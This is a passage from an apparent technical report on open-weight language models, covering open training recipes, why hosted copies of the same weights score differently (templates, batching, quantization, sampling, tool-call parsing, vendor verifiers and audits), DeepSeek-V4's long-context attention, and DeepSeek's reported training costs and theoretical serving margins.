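The project completed the first step in May 2025. It released 350,000 checked examples of R1's reasoning in mathematics, coding and science, along with a recipe for training a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The resulting model performs about as well as DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. The model card for *OpenR1-Distill-7B* attributes the small differences to the number of answers sampled per question.

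This was useful because DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples for its distilled models, and Hugging Face needed fewer than half as many. But the examples came from R1, so the project had shown how to pass R1's abilities on to a smaller model, not how to produce them. A year later, in May 2026, the first step was still the latest milestone on the project's page. The second step would probably require large new datasets, according to the plan, because outsiders don't have DeepSeek's practice questions.

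Others have carried out the later steps on a smaller scale. DAPO is in effect a version of the second step, though it starts from a Qwen model with undisclosed training data. In *Instella*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker AMD trained a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch on open data, fine-tuned it, and then applied GRPO in several stages with increasingly long answers. They released the data and settings for each part. The recipe still depends slightly on a model with private training data, because they used Qwen2.5-72B to create some of the mathematics problems for pre-training.

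### K2-Horizon

K2-Horizon shows how much more a developer can publish. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released this family of six models in November 2026. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters, and the largest is a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. By comparison, the model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, another fully open release, has 16 billion parameters.

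The institute released 380 checkpoints, covering every training stage of all six models, and 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data. It also published the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories, which include the software for pre-training, reinforcement learning and evaluation. Nearly everything is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

The release also describes problems that a shorter report might have left out, which can save other laboratories weeks of failed experiments. Long training on multi-step tasks made the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models prone to repeating themselves endlessly, so the team added a brief stage of preference tuning based on examples of the models' own loops. When the team applied its mathematics training to the smallest model, the answers lost their variety, as Yu and colleagues had also found. The team solved this by alternating between mathematics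 and coding.

Outsiders can also use the release for controlled comparisons. Four of the models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens and a pre-training recipe. One is a dense model with 32 billion parameters, and another is a mixture-of-experts model with about a seventh as many active parameters. The mixture-of-experts model matches the dense one or comes within a few points of it on every test. With most open-weight families, a researcher couldn't rule out that such a result came from one model having better data. Some uncertainty remains here too, because the mixture-of-experts model also uses a new form of attention.

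The largest K2-Horizon model holds up well against four open-weight models released at around the same time: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling. It ranked first or second on most tests of coding and of multi-step work with tools, although it is smaller than most of them. It scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, and beat all four. It was weaker on expert-level science. These results show that a developer can publish nearly its whole recipe and still compete with developers that don't. Whether fully open models have caught up with the best open-weight models is still unclear, because the team ran the comparison itself and didn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model.

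The main gap in the release is the data for mid-training and post-training. The institute published the pipelines that created these data and expects others to regenerate them. That could take a lot of work, since the largest model's mid-training alone used about 1.9 trillion tokens. Language models write part of the material and rarely produce the same text twice, so rerunning the pipelines would yield similar but not identical examples. Researchers searched Olmo 3's post-training data for reworded test questions, but nobody could search K2-Horizon's original examples in the same way. Ai2's release is therefore more complete for studying how post-training shaped a model's behaviour, even though K2-Horizon is larger and includes more checkpoints.

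### What a small laboratory can rebuild

Few laboratories could afford to run K2-Horizon's recipe. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even much smaller models would be expensive to retrain, costing $200,000 for OLMoE (a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active parameters), $719,000 for Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and over $1.5 million for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. OLMoE and SmolLM3-3B have published recipes that a university group could follow if it had the money.

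Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University designed a recipe for what they call "poor labs". In August 2026 they released Puro-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that they had trained from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used consumer graphics cards, starting with 24 RTX 5090s and later expanding to 96. Training took 17.6 days and 22,514 GPU-hours, or just under $6,900 at a rental price of about 31 cents per GPU-hour.

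Averaged over 15 tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, the finished Puro-2B beats Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and comes close to Qwen2.5-1.5B. A shorter run costing about $4,400 also beat Qwen2-1.5B. Both Qwen models date from 2024, and Puro-2B has somewhat more parameters than either. The costs cover only the two phases of the final run, not the earlier experiments that helped the team choose its data and settings. An investment firm provided the laboratory's computing power for free. Even so, the price is very low, and another group could skip many of the experiments by using the published recipe.

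Luo and colleagues used the architecture of Qwen3-1.7B, with a small change, for Puro-2B, but they had to assemble their own data from public sources. They matched Qwen's scores without finding out how Alibaba had achieved them. This may be enough for someone who needs a good small model, but it would not help a researcher who wants to know why a particular Qwen model behaves as it does.

Having the whole recipe let the team run an experiment that would be impossible with weights alone. Starting from the same checkpoint, they trained one version on randomly ordered data and another on data with the highest-quality documents, as measured by quality scores, placed last. For the second version, they also averaged the weights of six late checkpoints. They estimate that the first version would have needed 2.4 times as much compute to match the second, though this figure relies on a curve fitted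 to a small number of runs. The second version was still better at school mathematics after both received the same fine-tuning.

At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training K2-Horizon's largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens took about 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than 120 times the roughly 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> used to train Puro-2B. A small laboratory can read the K2-Horizon model's recipe, reuse its code and continue training from its checkpoints, but it can't check the recipe by running it from the beginning.

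## Why the same weights give different results when served

Running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of hardware, so most users send their requests to a hosting company instead. Moonshot's guide for Kimi K2, for example, calls for at least 16 data-centre GPUs to handle texts of up to about 128,000 tokens (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Ventor-QTest*). Users can often choose among ten or more hosts. These hosts start from the same files, but each has its own serving stack, and the choice of host can change a model's benchmark score by ten points or more.

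### From prompt to answer

The host's software first turns the conversation into a single string of text, using the markers in the model's chat template to separate the turns. The developer publishes the template with the weights, but the host's software has to fill it in correctly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how this step failed when an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine. The template needed an option that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that a model's code declared, and Kimi K2's code had not declared this one. Without the marker, the model often carried on the conversation as plain text when it should have replied or used a tool.

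The server then processes the prompt in a batch with other users' requests, because GPUs work much more efficiently that way. The rest of the batch can affect the answer, which it couldn't do if the arithmetic were exact. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 from left to right, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Software often changes the order to suit the size of the batch. The resulting errors are tiny, but they can decide which token comes next when two are almost equally likely, and everything after that token may differ.

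DeepSeek wrote its own routines for V4 to prevent this. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, they give a token bit-for-bit identical results wherever it sits in a batch, and DeepSeek uses them in both training and serving. A host that runs V4 with other routines has no such guarantee.

As the model processes the prompt, it stores keys and values in the KV cache. Hosts can save memory by storing these numbers less precisely or by accepting only shorter texts. Errors in handling the cache may appear only in long answers, so Moonshot checks for them with competition mathematics problems, allowing the model to write up to 98,304 tokens.

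Hosts can also quantize the weights, which means rounding them to fewer bits. A 4-bit number takes up a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one but has only 16 possible values. DeepSeek publishes most of V4's expert weights in a 4-bit format, and it trained the model to tolerate that. A model without such training is more likely to lose accuracy when a host rounds its weights.

For each new token, the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The host converts the scores into probabilities with

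*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*),

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature. It then draws a token at random. If two tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent at a temperature of 1, they have 91 and 9 per cent at 0.6. Another setting, top-p, rules out the least likely tokens. In Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the “Chain of Trust”*, the company traces a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for Kimi K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings. Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when that model reasons.

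A model requests a tool, such as a web search, by writing text in a fixed format that the host's software must recognise. In Kimi K2's format, each request should have a label beginning with "functions". If the conversation contained labels in another style, the model sometimes copied that style, and the serving software vLLM discarded otherwise valid requests. Moonshot's own service avoids this by renaming old labels before passing them to the model, a step nobody could have discovered from the weights.

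Finally, a host may screen prompts and answers with a separate filter, so that one host refuses a request that another answers.

### Comparing hosts with a reference

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way for customers to check a host without knowing anything about its software. The customer collects several answers to each prompt from the host and from a trusted copy of the model, and computes

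distance = *s*(reference, reference) + *s*(host, host) − 2 × *s*(reference, host),

where *s* measures how often two answers to the same prompt have the same character in the same position. If the host runs the model faithfully, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble each other, and the distance is close to zero. A statistical test then shows whether a larger distance could be due to chance.

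In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints (a model as offered by one host) from nine companies, covering four Llama models. They used 25 snippets of Wikipedia with ten continuations each, and added coding and chat prompts for the two smaller models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter the output. One of them was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

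A failed test doesn't show that a host's answers are worse. On the coding prompts, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times on that year's 30 AIME questions at each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Simon Willison, 2025) reports a median score of 93.3 per cent, or 28 correct answers, at six hosts, but 86.7 per cent at Groq, 83.3 at Amazon and 80 at Microsoft's Azure. CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models, came last with 36.7 per cent.

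Azure's problem was an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning level users requested and always used medium. A customer who had tried only Azure could easily have blamed the model. Microsoft fixed the problem, and within days both Azure and Groq scored 93.3 per cent.

### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot set up its own test after users complained that Kimi K2 handled tools badly at some hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and to Moonshot's own service. It first measures how well the two agree on when to use a tool:

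F1 = 2*B* / (2*B* + *H* + *M*),

where *B* is the number of requests on which both called a tool, *H* the number on which only the host did and *M* the number on which only Moonshot did. Sampling is random, so Moonshot's service agrees with itself only about 84 per cent of the time on the September 2025 version of K2. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 80. The second measure is the share of tool calls that have the correct form.

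The table shows some of the results for that version from 15 November 2025. It includes two open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, which Moonshot tested alongside the hosts.

| Host or engine | Agreement (F1) | Tool calls | Correct form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Chutes | At least 80% | 1,271 | 96.7% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
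| SGLang | At least 80% | 1,269 | 73.1% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

The model called tools about half as often when served by Nebius as when served by Moonshot, which suggests a fault early in the process, perhaps in the template. Malformed calls were the more common problem. Both engines and four of the hosts scored between 72 and 76 per cent for correctly formed calls, so their errors probably had the same cause.

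The vLLM engineer's work points to a likely cause. At first, only 218 of K2's tool calls succeeded on vLLM. After Moonshot corrected its template, 1,007 of 1,325 did. In some of the remaining failures, the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time, though Moonshot was helping to add one.

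Moonshot was therefore comparing the hosts with its weights plus unreleased software, so a host could run the weights perfectly and still do badly. Moonshot did advise hosts to constrain the format of tool calls and to rename old labels, and some reached 100 per cent. It competes with the hosts it grades, but it published the testing code and half of the requests, so the hosts can check much of the result.

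In 2026 Moonshot extended the verifier to six checks, which also cover sampling settings, images, long answers and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs. The company now gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before release. It argues that the knowledge needed to run open weights correctly must also be open.

### Audits from 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a regular index of hosts' accuracy in August. The company runs the official weights on its own machines, following the developer's instructions, and expresses each host's score as a percentage of that reference score. The index averages results from tests of tool use, difficult science questions and recall from long texts. On the tool-use test, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 per cent, while the reference scored 37 per cent. A host with that score would still have an index of about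 86 per cent if it matched the reference on the other two tests.

The causes varied by model. With Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the main problem was that some hosts limited the length of answers, which cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. The strictest scored half the reference score or less on the science questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error.

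Hosts don't necessarily get better at serving a model as it ages. In October 2026, more than a year after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High)* listed accuracies ranging from 72 per cent of the reference at Google to 101 per cent at Amazon, which had been among the weakest hosts in 2025. Speed did not reliably predict accuracy. Cerebras, the fastest host at about 1,650 tokens per second, scored 87 per cent, while SambaNova scored 98 per cent at about 700 tokens per second, which was still several times faster than most of its rivals.

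Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent used a more sensitive test on DeepSeek models hosted by six other companies. They sent 12 fixed prompts to each host 50 times, counted the one-token answers and compared the counts with the probabilities from DeepSeek's own service. Their score is a version of the *D*<sub>KL</sub> measure that DeepSeek uses in distillation. If DeepSeek's service gives two answers equal probability and a host gives them 80 and 20 per cent, the score is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19. The six hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, all differences far too large to be chance, while a repeat test of DeepSeek's own service scored almost exactly zero.

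This is consistent with Artificial Analysis's finding that most hosts of V4 Pro are as accurate as the reference. A host can shift the probabilities of many tokens without making more mistakes, and Wu, Ying and colleagues found little connection between their scores and accuracy on a test of graduate-level science. They suspect that rare, large deviations do more damage in long tasks. At DigitalOcean, the host with the largest such deviations, the success rate on programming tasks fell from 82.6 per cent in the quarter of tasks that required the least from the model to 13.6 per cent in the quarter that required the most. This is weak evidence, because long tasks are harder at any host and the gap between DigitalOcean and the others did not grow steadily with length. Tencent also sells cloud services and competes with several of the companies it tested.

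### What DeepSeek has published about serving

DeepSeek has released many parts of its serving stack, but not the whole stack. During one week in February 2025, it published several libraries. FlashMLA computes attention on NVIDIA chips, DeepEP moves data between GPUs that hold different experts, and DeepGEMM multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers. Others balance the work among GPUs and store data across many machines. DeepSeek then published an overview of its service, including a theoretical profit margin.

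In April 2025 DeepSeek explained why it could not release its full inference engine as it stood. The company had built the engine from a version of vLLM that was by then more than a year old and had changed it heavily for its own models. The engine also depended on DeepSeek's internal tools for managing its machines, and the company said its small team could not maintain a large public project. It promised instead to share individual features and improvements with existing open-source engines.

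These are believable reasons for not supporting a public engine, but weaker reasons for not publishing the code, since other developers could learn from it even if they couldn't run it. A company that sells access to its models also has a commercial reason to keep the code private, and DeepSeek's explanation is consistent with both motives.

The V4 report continues the pattern. DeepSeek describes and releases MegaMoE, a program that lets GPUs exchange data and compute at the same time, and reports that typical serving workloads run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with it. But the chapter on the inference engine mostly refers back to V3 and focuses on the KV cache.

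DeepSeek keeps parts of the cache on disk so that it doesn't have to process the same opening text again when many requests share it. V4 stores most of its keys and values in compressed form, but each layer also needs uncompressed ones for the latest 128 tokens. Saved for a whole text, the uncompressed entries would take up about eight times as much space as the compressed ones. The report describes three ways to handle them:

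- DeepSeek can save them all, which avoids any recomputation but writes a great deal of data that it will never read.
- It can save them at regular intervals and recompute what follows the last saved point.
- It can save none and rebuild them from the compressed entries. Each layer's entries depend on the previous 128 tokens in the layer below, so V4-Pro, with 61 layers, has to reprocess 128 × 61 = 7,808 tokens.

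In its report, DeepSeek says it chooses among the three "depending on specific deployment scenarios", but doesn't say which it uses where or how far apart the saved points are. The choice shouldn't change the model's answers, but it affects the cost of serving them. An agent working through a long task sends the same growing text repeatedly, so cached text can make up most of its input. According to *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*, DeepSeek charges $1.32 per million tokens of new input for the August 2026 version of V4 Pro and $0.044 for cached input, a thirtieth as much, and the caching system makes this discount possible.

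### Muse Spark Open

In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and gave hosts more ready-made software for it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven engines and libraries that could run the model on the first day, including vLLM, SGLang and Apple's MLX, and several companies that already hosted it. Moonshot similarly recommends vLLM, SGLang and a third engine, TokenSpeed, for Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis.

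Meta also supplied optimised kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) reports that they run 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast as kernels written for specific hardware, and that hosts can tune them automatically for other chips. Throughput for the whole model rose by only 3 per cent on AMD's MI350, possibly because these operations take up little of the total running time. For example, doubling the speed of operations that account for 6 per cent of the running time makes the whole model only about 3 per cent faster.

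Working support in common engines is probably more useful to users than the kernels, because each host doesn't have to find template faults like those that affected Kimi K2. But Meta's hosted version of Muse Spark 1.2 isn't an exact reference for checking a host, because the open weights had extra safety training.

### Who gains when developers withhold serving knowledge

A developer that sells access to its own open-weight model competes with every other company that hosts the model. If the developer has private software that serves the model more cheaply or accurately than its competitors can, it can attract more customers or keep more of the revenue. Its service can also look better when other companies host the model poorly.

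However, poor hosting also damages the model's reputation. Moonshot worries that users who can't tell a weak model from a badly configured one will stop trusting open models. This gives developers a good reason to share whatever hosts need for correct answers, while keeping private the techniques that only cut costs. DeepSeek's disclosures roughly fit this pattern, though it has also released many cost-saving tools.

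Some people see little harm in withholding an engine, arguing that open-source engines soon catch up. Prices for DeepSeek V4 Pro partly support this. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis put DeepSeek's average price at $0.18 per million tokens, while the next cheapest host, GMI, charged $0.31 and DeepInfra charged $0.59. By early December, when hosts were running the newer version of the model, the gap was much smaller. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares the cost and time to complete an average task from its benchmark suite.

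| Host | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $1.77 | 19.3 |
| Nebius | $1.85 | 22.4 |
| Novita | $1.86 | 21.8 |
| DigitalOcean | $2.20 | 13.1 |
| Baseten | $4.95 | 13.0 |

Nebius and Novita cost only about 5 per cent more than DeepSeek. Two hosts were a third faster, although DigitalOcean failed to complete about 9 per cent of requests.

The two comparisons use different measures, and DeepSeek raised its prices when it released the new version, which would have narrowed the gap even if no other host had improved its software. Prices are also an imperfect guide to costs, since a host can sell at a loss to win customers. Speed depends partly on the hardware and on how many users share each GPU, so Baseten's lead over DeepSeek may reflect a choice to charge more for faster answers rather than a better engine. Still, other companies were offering DeepSeek's model at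 a similar price less than four months after the new version came out, even though DeepSeek had kept its engine private.

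## Efficiency methods and reported training costs

DeepSeek can charge low prices for V4 partly because the model's design, which it has published in detail, reduces the compute needed to process long texts. It has been less consistent about disclosing training costs. It gave the number of GPU hours and an assumed price for V3, released in December 2024, but neither for V4, so outsiders have to estimate V4's training cost.

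### How DeepSeek-V4 handles long texts

With ordinary attention, the millionth token of a text requires about a million comparisons in every layer. V4 reduces this number in two ways and mostly alternates between them from layer to layer.

The first method, compressed sparse attention, merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, a weighted average whose weights the model learns. (Each entry also draws on the four tokens before, so neighbouring entries overlap.) A text of a million tokens produces 250,000 entries. A small component called the indexer then gives each entry *s* a score,

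*I<sub>s</sub>* = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *w<sub>h</sub>* × max(0, *q<sub>h</sub>* · *k<sub>s</sub>*),

where *k<sub>s</sub>* is a short key for the entry, *q<sub>h</sub>* is one of 64 short queries computed from the new token, and *w<sub>h</sub>* is the weight of that query. The larger model, V4-Pro, attends only to the 1,024 entries with the highest scores. The indexer still has to score all 250,000, so DeepSeek does that part in 4-bit arithmetic.

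Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. This leaves about 7,800 entries for a million tokens, few enough for the model to use them all. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10 and 7 per cent. The savings are smaller for shorter texts. On a short prompt, V4-Pro probably needs more computation than V3.2, because it has 49 billion active parameters to V3.2's 37 billion and there is little attention computation to save.

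DeepSeek also says V4's cache is about 2 per cent of the size it would be in a common design with eight keys and eight values per layer. The published settings are enough to check this. The common design stores 2 × 8 × 128 two-byte numbers, or 4,096 bytes, per token in each layer. An entry in V4 has 512 numbers and serves as both key and value. DeepSeek stores 64 of the numbers in two bytes each and the rest in one, for a total of 576 bytes. In a layer with the lighter compression, four tokens share an entry, so each token takes 144 bytes, plus 16 for the indexer's key. In a heavily compressed layer, each token takes 4.5 bytes. The average over V4-Pro's 61 layers is about 81 bytes, which is 2 per cent of 4,096. For a million tokens, the whole cache is roughly 5 gigabytes instead of 250.

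Storing the expert weights in 4 bits also saves memory. During post-training, DeepSeek kept a 32-bit copy of these weights, rounded it to 4 bits for each calculation and applied the training updates to the 32-bit copy, so the model learned to work with rounded weights. For now, the gain comes from storing and moving less data, because current chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek expects that future chips could do the 4-bit by 8-bit multiplications a third more efficiently.

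Compression may reduce quality. On a test of finding passages in long texts, V4-Pro's results are stable up to about 128,000 tokens and then decline. At a million tokens it scores 83.5, compared with 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because the three models differ in other ways too.

### How methods spread between developers

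Much of V4's design came from other teams' work. DeepSeek credits OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss for the clamping that stabilised V4's training. It cites the same paper and earlier academic work for the attention sink, an extra term that lets part of a layer ignore the preceding text when nothing in it is relevant. Hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information between layers, also came from another team. DeepSeek found that they often made training unstable when it stacked many layers, so it added a mathematical constraint to prevent this.

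Keller Jordan and others introduced the optimizer, Muon, in 2024, and a team at Moonshot adapted it to large language models in 2025. DeepSeek adopted Moonshot's way of rescaling the updates, which let it reuse the learning rates it had chosen for its previous optimizer. DeepSeek left out another technique, QK-Clip, because V4's attention could prevent the same problem more simply.

Other developers have in turn used DeepSeek's methods. Moonshot based the architecture of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3, and ByteDance and AMD built on DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm. Closed developers can read the same papers, but outsiders cannot tell how much they have borrowed.

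Using a published method well can still take a lot of work. DeepSeek released code for V4's attention with the weights, and it had already shared its *open infra index*, a collection of efficiency tools, in 2025. Yet V4 ran poorly on AMD's chips in the first days after its release. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times as fast by day 26. The improvement was that large mostly because V4 had been so slow at first, but a host that relied on AMD hardware would have had to wait weeks for competitive speed.

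### Estimating training computation

Pre-training V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. Processing a token takes two of these, because the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The formula leaves out post-training, the comparisons between tokens in attention, failed experiments, and any work that DeepSeek repeated after training became unstable. The true total for V4-Pro is therefore higher, but the published information doesn't show by how much.

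Outsiders can use the released files to confirm the formula's active parameter count, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the other input, the number of tokens.

The ratio of training tokens to active parameters also shows how developers trade training costs against serving costs. V3 processed 400 tokens for each active parameter, V4-Pro about 670 and V4-Flash about 2,460. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this ratio had grown 3.1-fold a year among open-weight models since 2022. Recent models had about 20 times as much data per parameter as Chinchilla, a 2022 study, recommended for the best model from a fixed training budget. A developer with many users can sensibly exceed the recommended ratio, because extra training is a one-off expense and a smaller model is cheaper every time someone uses it.

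By the formula, pre-training V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a quarter fewer than V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, its base model beats V3.2's, an updated version of V3's, on most benchmarks. DeepSeek attributes this to better architecture, data and training methods. Because the data are private, other developers can't tell how much of this efficiency gain they could copy.

### The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3

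*DeepSeek-V4* does not give the GPU hours, cost or number of chips used for training. DeepSeek was much more open about V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the training time on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
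| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The formula provides a check on the reported GPU hours. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters takes about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. To finish in 2,664,000 GPU hours, each chip would have had to perform about 343 trillion operations a second. The H800's theoretical maximum is about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. DeepSeek used both formats, so its chips would have had to run at between 17 and 35 per cent of their theoretical maximum. A skilled team could readily achieve this. The Shenzhen group that did further training on V4 reached 34 per cent on Huawei's chips.

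The claim is therefore plausible, but the check can't confirm it. A figure several times too low would fail the check, because it would require chips to run faster than their maximum speed. But if DeepSeek had really used 4 million GPU hours, the check would not detect the difference. DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. At 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes exactly 2,664,000 GPU hours. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs would take 54 days to complete this, which fits its statement that pre-training took less than two months.

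DeepSeek wrote that the $5.6 million covered only the official training run and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to measure its effect.) The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of acquiring data. DeepSeek used one of its R1 models to train V3 during post-training. The 5,000 GPU hours reported for post-training probably don't cover the training of that R1 model, since they amount to less than two and a half hours on the full cluster.

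These excluded costs could easily exceed the headline figure. Renting the same 2,048 GPUs for a year at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $36 million, and a laboratory needs GPUs for experiments all year.

If DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro as efficiently as V3, pre-training would have taken about 7.9 million H800 hours and cost just under $16 million at the same hourly price. This is a very rough guess because V4 has a different architecture and may have been trained on different chips.

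DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000 for turning V3's base model into R1, equivalent to 147,000 GPU hours at $2 an hour. Quoting this as the cost of R1 leaves out the base model. Adding V3's reported cost brings the total to $5.87 million, 95 per cent of it for V3, and this still excludes most of the research.

### What the press and investors made of it

People who repeated the V3 figure often left out its qualifications. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a paper comparing the GPT and DeepSeek families, sets V3's "$5–6M" beside about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a passage that doesn't mention the exclusions. It also attributes the figure to the version of V3 released in March 2025, although DeepSeek had published the figure three months earlier. News reports likewise contrasted DeepSeek's spending with that of OpenAI and other rivals. ThePrint adds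 that the H800 was less powerful than the chips available to American companies, which made investors doubt those companies' plans to spend billions of dollars on hardware.

On 27 January 2025, NVIDIA lost over half a trillion dollars in market value. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* describes the loss as temporary and notes that it came 33 days after DeepSeek released V3's weights. The delay suggests that V3's reported training cost didn't cause the fall alone, since the figure had been public since December. R1, released a week before the fall, showed that a Chinese company could roughly match OpenAI's best reasoning model at mathematics. The low cost then made that achievement look like a threat to demand for chips.

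DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is the notional rent for a single training run. Investors who compared it with the billions that American companies planned to spend were comparing one run with data centres that train many models, run experiments and serve users for years. The figure did show that one run could produce a very strong model at a surprisingly low price, but it gave little indication of what a company would need to spend to develop such a model.

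### The theoretical 545 per cent margin

DeepSeek published a second set of financial figures on 1 March 2025, covering the serving of V3 and R1. It reported a theoretical profit of 545 per cent of its costs over 24 hours. The Decoder reports that the models processed 608 billion input tokens in that period, 56.3 per cent of them from the cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek multiplied these token counts by R1's prices, which Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists.

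| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

The total matches DeepSeek's own figure of $562,027 apart from rounding. DeepSeek put its costs at $87,072, again assuming $2 per GPU hour, which corresponds to an average of 1,814 GPUs. The profit is then

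($562,027 − $87,072) / $87,072 ≈ 5.45,

or 545 per cent of the cost. Companies normally express a profit margin as a share of revenue, and by that measure it would be about 85 per cent. Headlines that called 545 per cent a profit margin made an already high number look even more extraordinary.

The revenue was largely hypothetical. DeepSeek acknowledged that its actual revenue was substantially lower, because V3 was priced lower than R1, the website and app were free, and developers paid less at night. The costs covered only GPU rental, not research, training or staff. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) welcomed the transparency but stressed that the profit was only potential.

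The result is sensitive to these assumptions. If DeepSeek had collected half the theoretical revenue, its profit would have fallen to 223 per cent of its costs, and doubling the GPU price instead would have had the same effect. DeepSeek would have lost money on serving if it had collected less than about 15 per cent of the theoretical revenue. It didn't disclose what share it actually collected, so the figures don't show whether the service made a profit. However, they suggest that R1's prices were well above the cost of the GPUs needed to serve a paying customer.

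The prices were public, but the token counts and the number of GPUs come only from DeepSeek. Its figures imply an average of about 1,070 output tokens per second per GPU, in addition to processing the input. Because the weights are open, other hosts can at least test whether such speeds are possible.

At $87,072 a day, serving the two models for 64 days would have cost as much as V3's official training run. This helps explain why DeepSeek put so much effort into making V4 cheap to serve.

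### What closed developers disclose

Outsiders can't confidently apply the compute formula to closed models such as Claude, because the developers don't publish the number of active parameters or training tokens. Outside estimates can therefore be badly wrong. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

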